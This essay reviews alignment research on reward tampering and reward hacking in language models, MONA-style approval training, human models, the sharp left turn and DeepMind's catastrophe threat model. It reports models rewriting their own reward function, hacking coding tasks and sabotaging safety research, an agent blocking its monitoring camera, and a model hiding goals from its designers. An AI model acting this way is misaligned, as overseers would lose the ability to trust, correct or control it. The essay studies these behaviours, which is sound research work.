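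Their method makes demanding assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that experimenters can alter any part of the system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a continuous measure. One of the paper's criticisms is that the 2022 method can find an agent in one version of a model but not in another that is essentially the same.

### Reward hacking in language models

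Tampering is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. The 2020 agents tampered in a world designed to make tampering easy. There is now much more evidence from language models, although most of it concerns reward hacking in general.

The most direct evidence on tampering comes from a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training didn't eliminate it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats this as weak evidence because such a training sequence may never arise naturally.

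In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on text versions of DeepMind's 2017 safety gridworlds. In one, where the agent can earn reward by corrupting its own observations, GPT-5-mini earned an observed reward of 13.3 but scored only 3.4 on the hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Further reinforcement learning on smaller models widened such gaps. But the prompts didn't tell the models what the task was, which probably explains part of the gaps. When Çağatan and Zhao explained the goal of a boat race to one model, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still well below the maximum of about 45.

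A low rate of reward hacking on one benchmark is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But in *SpecBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 hacked in 84% of runs on a set of tasks about writing fast low-level code.

Reward hacking may also affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic and Redwood Research taught a model about known hacks and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to hack, and it also sabotaged safety research in 12% of tests. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour but not the hacking. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi expects this fix to work on more capable models too, but not completely on a sufficiently advanced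 one.

Developers now face a problem similar to the one with REALab's detector when they use a monitor to flag bad behaviour and then penalise it, because the model may learn to exploit the monitor's blind spots. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) presents a method that uses the monitor only to choose which of the model's parameters to update, leaving the reward unchanged.

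DeepMind has also developed approval-based training further. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to choose each step based only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on proper tests it hadn't seen.

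Like the 2020 work, MONA uses short-sighted training and approval. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show that MONA removes the incentive to set up later hacks. They cite decoupled approval as a similar approach with stronger assumptions. MONA gives feedback on the action taken rather than on a separately sampled one, so an agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about that action. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as hard-coding the expected answers in the programming task.

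The approval also must not depend on what happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of a model in a simulated loan office, the agent learned to hint at applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the copy's decisions followed those hints.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces one of the original results in a small grid where an agent can block the camera that monitors it. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), includes this kind of training but notes that it reduces performance, since an agent can't learn good strategies whose value its overseer doesn't recognize. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was "probably unnecessary" for the systems of the time, and advised developers to try better monitoring first.

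## Judging how advanced AI could fail

MONA and decoupled approval both reward an agent for doing what an overseer approves of. Kumar had reservations about that idea before working on it. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Scott Garrabrant asked researchers to put more effort into AGI that doesn't depend on modelling people.

That essay and a 2022 list of arguments about capabilities and alignment show Kumar's own thinking. The posts on the "sharp left turn" and on the most likely route to catastrophe came from DeepMind's alignment team, so they show views that several people could agree on.

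### Should AI learn what people want?

Kumar and Garrabrant use "human model" to mean a learned model of human preferences or of some other part of human thinking, such as a program that predicts whether people would approve of an outcome. What people approve of can differ from what they would want on reflection, because they have limited time and information.

Suppose developers want an AGI to design a transit system for a new city. They first test the AGI on invented cities, and its designs look good. This is fairly strong evidence that the designs are good if the AGI knows about transport but not about people. However, if it can also predict what reviewers like, it may have found designs that impress them but don't work.

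Suppose, for illustration, that half of all proposed designs are good and reviewers approve 90% of those. If they also approve 10% of the bad designs, an approved design has a 90% chance of being good. If the system makes its bad designs attractive enough that reviewers approve 80% of them, the chance falls to 53%.

Avoiding human models doesn't entirely remove this problem, because developers who keep rejecting flawed designs and adjusting the system will gradually select for flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant thought this selection pressure was weaker, because it acts only when someone intervenes.

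They also worried that a bug could reverse a system's goal, in which case it would be better for the goal to be about puzzles than about human happiness. OpenAI later had a small accident of this kind while training GPT-2 on human ratings. A bug flipped the sign of the reward, along with the sign of a penalty that kept the text natural. Raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write it fluently. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

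Their list of risks also included manipulation, which is easier for a system that understands people, and threats from outsiders who could exploit a system that cares about human values. A detailed enough model of a person might also be able to suffer.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged the drawbacks of building AI without human models. It isn't obvious how to get from an excellent theorem prover to a good future, and people usually leave something out when they specify a task by hand. Information about people also gets in through the task itself, since a transit system is for people and even an abstract puzzle contains clues about whoever designed it. They didn't consider their case decisive, but thought designers should decide early whether to model people very well or not at all.

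The most detailed objection in the comments was that a useful system has to know a lot about what people want. Each bit of that information halves the number of behaviours the system might choose, so twenty bits would narrow a million possibilities to about one. A system with few of those bits will be safer in some ways but much less useful. On this view, research on AI without human models matters mainly if the world coordinates to avoid AI with them, or if one group gets far enough ahead to give up some performance. The commenter repeated the objection in a later review of the essay and had serious qualms about plans that depend on either condition. A separate short comment credited the essay with drawing attention to a neglected approach.

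Another reader defended the value of independence with some arithmetic. If three safety measures each have a 60% chance of preventing an accident and fail independently, at least one works 94% of the time. If they always fail together, the figure is only 60%.

AI developers have mostly done the opposite, training their most capable systems on huge amounts of human writing, which Kumar and Garrabrant had named as a likely source of human models. Their hope of steering AI away from those models now looks unlikely to be met, but their argument about audits applies to every system that learned from people and needs people to check its work.

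### Will capabilities carry over further than alignment?

Training covers only some of the situations an AI will meet. An AI's capabilities generalise if it still performs well in new situations, and its alignment generalises if it still does what people intended. In 2022, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI claimed that capabilities would generalise further than alignment.

Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* makes the case by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and the apes did so because they enjoyed food and sex. Their human descendants can reason about genetic fitness, but they don't organise their lives around it, and they invented condoms to have sex without conceiving.

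Kumar thought the claim needed more detailed arguments and spent a few hours collecting them, with help from colleagues. *Will Capabilities Generalise More?* (June 2022) lists nine arguments for the claim and seven against, without taking a side.

Several of the arguments concern simplicity. General intelligence may rest on a few principles that systems would learn under many kinds of training, and the world follows fairly simple laws, but human values may have no such short description. The same intelligence can serve almost any goal, and developers have little control over which one it ends up with. The counterargument is that alignment only requires pointing the system to what it has already learned. For example, training GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while fine-tuning it to summarise text cost thousands.

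The quality of feedback is another point of dispute. A system with false beliefs makes bad predictions, which training corrects, but a system with the wrong goal can score well for a long time. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that training labels contain errors and that agents find strategies nobody thought of, so better alignment doesn't reliably improve the score. But developers also train on human preferences, may use AI to help them judge other AI, and can inspect a model's internals or test it in simulated situations.

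Competence also makes an AI harder to correct, because a good planner gets around obstacles, including a person trying to change its goal. But practical intelligence may not look much like ideal planning. People want many things and rarely pursue one to the limit, and a chip-design program may not need goals in the wider world.

The remaining arguments concern the pace of development. Companies have stronger incentives to improve capabilities than alignment, and today's shallow alignment methods may stop working if capabilities jump suddenly. But if companies are already working hard to improve AI in every valuable field, progress should be smooth, and they can test each method on a slightly weaker system first.

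One commenter disputed the evolution analogy, pointing out that people still seek food, status, sex and children, which are the things evolution could select for. By that standard, human alignment has held up reasonably well.

In the same comments, John Wentworth argued that feedback alone can't solve alignment, because any signal will fail under enough optimisation pressure and the people who are supposed to notice often can't tell what went wrong even afterwards. A researcher posting as TurnTrout replied that feedback changes how an AI thinks, but doesn't necessarily become something the AI pursues. Penalising a lie might therefore make a model more honest without making it care about penalties. Kumar sketched a reply that if training selects hard enough for high feedback, it should eventually find a system that pursues feedback. TurnTrout disagreed, pointing out that people learn from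 rewards but don't generally live to maximise them.

I lean neither way, and I wouldn't expect Kumar's list to settle the question, because both camps rely on analogies and on models much weaker than the ones they are arguing about.

### The sharp left turn

A sharp left turn is a hypothesised rapid gain in AI capabilities during which earlier alignment methods stop working. The idea came from Soares, and Krakovna has said that members of the DeepMind team interpreted it differently. In August 2022 Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Kumar and Mary Phuong broke it into three claims:

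- An AI's capabilities will generalise to many areas it wasn't trained for.
- Alignment methods that used to work will fail during this transition.
- People won't be able to stop the transition or align the system in time.

They added two optional claims that would make matters worse: that capabilities in different areas generalise at the same time, and that this happens in a sudden jump.

Most of the proposed mechanisms for the first claim involve improvement that happens outside ordinary training, which adjusts a model's parameters. A model might write notes to itself until its knowledge passes some critical point. Taking away the notes may not prevent this, because the model's outputs change the world and can return as later inputs. Training might also produce a general method of learning that replaces a collection of narrow tricks. Or an explanation of how to reason step by step might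 let a model do a week's worth of thinking with the computation it used to need for a day's.

A sudden jump could happen if one missing skill is holding back many others. For example, a model might learn a lot about how companies train AI before it learns that it is being trained. Once it has this situational awareness, it can use the rest of its knowledge to plan. Its parameters don't have to change at that moment, so an alignment method that works by changing them would have no chance to take effect.

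The team said less about why alignment methods would fail. They repeated the arguments that alignment has no simple core and that capable planners resist correction, and left the mechanisms for a second post. For the third claim, they suggested that people might miss a fast transition, or see it coming but run out of time.

The second post, which Krakovna, Varma, Kumar and Rohin Shah published in November 2022, is mainly about a plan in which developers would look for a model with good goals before the transition and then rely on it to preserve those goals. The order in which the model learns things matters, because a model that understands its situation while it has bad goals has a reason to hide them.

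| What developers detect | What they do |
| --- | --- |
| Situational awareness without goals | Restart the search |
| Harmful goals or early signs of deception | Restart the search |
| A coming jump in capabilities, before the model has good goals | Restart the search |
| Good goals without situational awareness | Train the model to understand its situation |

A model with good goals should try to preserve them, since a successor with different goals would do less to achieve them. To succeed, it also has to foresee what might change them. The team thought this ability could come before strong general planning. For example, many people who aren't especially good planners can predict that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers.

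The weakest part of the plan is detection. The team acknowledged that methods for reading a model's internals could identify simple facts but were still far from identifying complex goals, and that deceptive models might greatly outnumber good ones. Restarting also has a problem similar to the one with audits, because repeated restarts will favour models with any kinds of deception that the detectors miss.

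A commenter raised the separate problem that a model could keep its old goals perfectly and still do terrible things with new abilities, because those goals were never quite what people wanted. Krakovna agreed that this was a significant challenge, but expected a model whose real goal was to be helpful to ask for feedback when its understanding of the world changed.

In a later review, Krakovna still endorsed the division into claims but treated the sharp left turn as a special case of a broader threat. In her view, an AI catastrophe would need capabilities that generalise and people who fail to intervene, but not a sudden jump in capabilities or alignment methods that are fundamentally unsuited to stronger systems.

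In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes uses the term more narrowly, to mean the point at which AI begins open-ended autonomous learning, working out new ideas and checking whether they make sense without a person supplying the answers. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons in 100,000 years with much the same brains, so a system could improve enormously this way without getting larger. Byrnes, who ends up mostly pessimistic, thinks the usual comparison with human evolution is poor and that part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI.

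In the comments on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, one reader was more hopeful because developers can learn from each generation of models and fix what is missing before the next. Byrnes replied that this amounts to saying a sharp left turn won't happen because it hasn't happened yet. His reply is a little unfair, since the reader also gave a reason to expect small steps and made an exception for AI that improves itself. But Byrnes is right that gradual progress so far is weak evidence about whether the way progress happens will change.

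### The route to catastrophe DeepMind's team found likeliest

Krakovna collected the team's work in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022). The collection includes *Clarifying AI X-risk*, which Kumar wrote with Zachary Kenton, Shah and five others after they compared published accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

They sorted these accounts by technical cause. In specification gaming, the feedback during training is wrong, as with the points given to the robot that tips out its toy box. In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback is right, but the model learns a different goal that also fits the feedback and competently pursues that goal in new situations.

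Kumar and others at DeepMind demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in 2022 with Gopher, a language model. They gave it ten example conversations in which a computer asks the user for the value of each unknown in an expression such as x + y − 3, then works out the answer. Every expression had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it still asked at least one needless question, such as "What's 6?", before answering. The examples were all correct, but they were consistent with both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first".

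The team was concerned that a mistaken goal, harmless in a model that asks silly questions, could give a far more capable model a reason to seek power. Five of the accounts they reviewed combined both technical causes with this kind of power-seeking, and the team settled on a similar one. They expected AGI to come from large models fine-tuned on human feedback. That fine-tuning might produce a system that plans towards a goal its designers didn't intend and hides this because the designers could otherwise stop it. Researchers would fail to detect the deception, and decision-makers might not understand the warning signs in time.

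This is the team's view of how a catastrophe would happen if one occurred, so it doesn't show how likely the team or Kumar thought a catastrophe was.

One critic thought the account had unnecessary steps, because training on human feedback already rewards a model for misleading its raters, whether or not it has a plan, much as people often deceive others by first deceiving themselves. If companies then hand much of the economy to such systems, things could go badly wrong without any scheming. A co-author, speaking personally, guessed that about 20 misalignment catastrophes would involve deliberate deception for every one that didn't. The co-author also found deliberate deception more useful to study, because an AI that knows it is doing something unwanted has knowledge that researchers might be able to extract.

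Google DeepMind (2025) still used the two technical causes, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, to explain misalignment. Krakovna also stands by the categories, but is unsure how likely language models are to develop the persistent goals that deliberate deception requires.

Experiments since then give some support to both sides of the argument about generalisation. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3, an OpenAI model, to reason about rules against covert actions. Across 26 tests unlike its training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some of that improvement may be specific to tests, because models often recognised that they were being tested and behaved better when they did. Safety training generalised less well in the model that Anthropic and Redwood Research taught to hack its coding tasks. Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave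 well in chats, but it kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent. Both experiments test whether good behaviour carries over to new tasks, but neither follows a model through a large gain in capability, which is the case Soares and Yudkowsky had in mind.

### Agency, meaning and consent

All of these arguments assume that an AI can have goals and plan how to reach them. Kumar has tried to make those ideas more precise, most formally in *Discovering Agents*. In October 2021 Krakovna and Kumar used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, to define two features of optimisation. One is how well a pattern still reaches its target after a disturbance, and the other is how easily a small change can give it a new target. The same month, Kumar and Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *P₂B* that most good plans include steps towards making better plans. Getting money, knowledge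 or allies helps with almost any goal because it improves later planning.

Kumar was the sole author of *Autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* (2022), a paper about meaning. He thinks keeping symbols connected to the things they stand for is a core part of intelligent behaviour. A shop's stock list, for example, stops being useful if nobody updates it when goods leave the shelves. Kumar hoped that understanding how a system maintains such connections would help explain what it means for a machine to try to do the right thing.

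*Consent across power differentials*, one of the newest posts in Kumar's list (July 2024), is about how to respect the wishes of someone over whom you have a lot of control. A babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in each situation can influence what the child says it wants just by choosing the situation. Any test of whether the child agrees has the same weakness, even if the babysitter means well.

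Kumar thinks a single agreement isn't enough, because people need room to change their minds and to object to things they couldn't have foreseen. The only true solution may be to reduce the difference in power, although Kumar doubts anyone could remove it completely. One reader answered that a superintelligence acting in its user's interests should sometimes act without consent, as a babysitter does when distracting a baby from danger. Another suggested that when people are much less capable, it is appropriate to care about their welfare rather than their choices. Kumar was "very wary" of that view because it invites paternalism.
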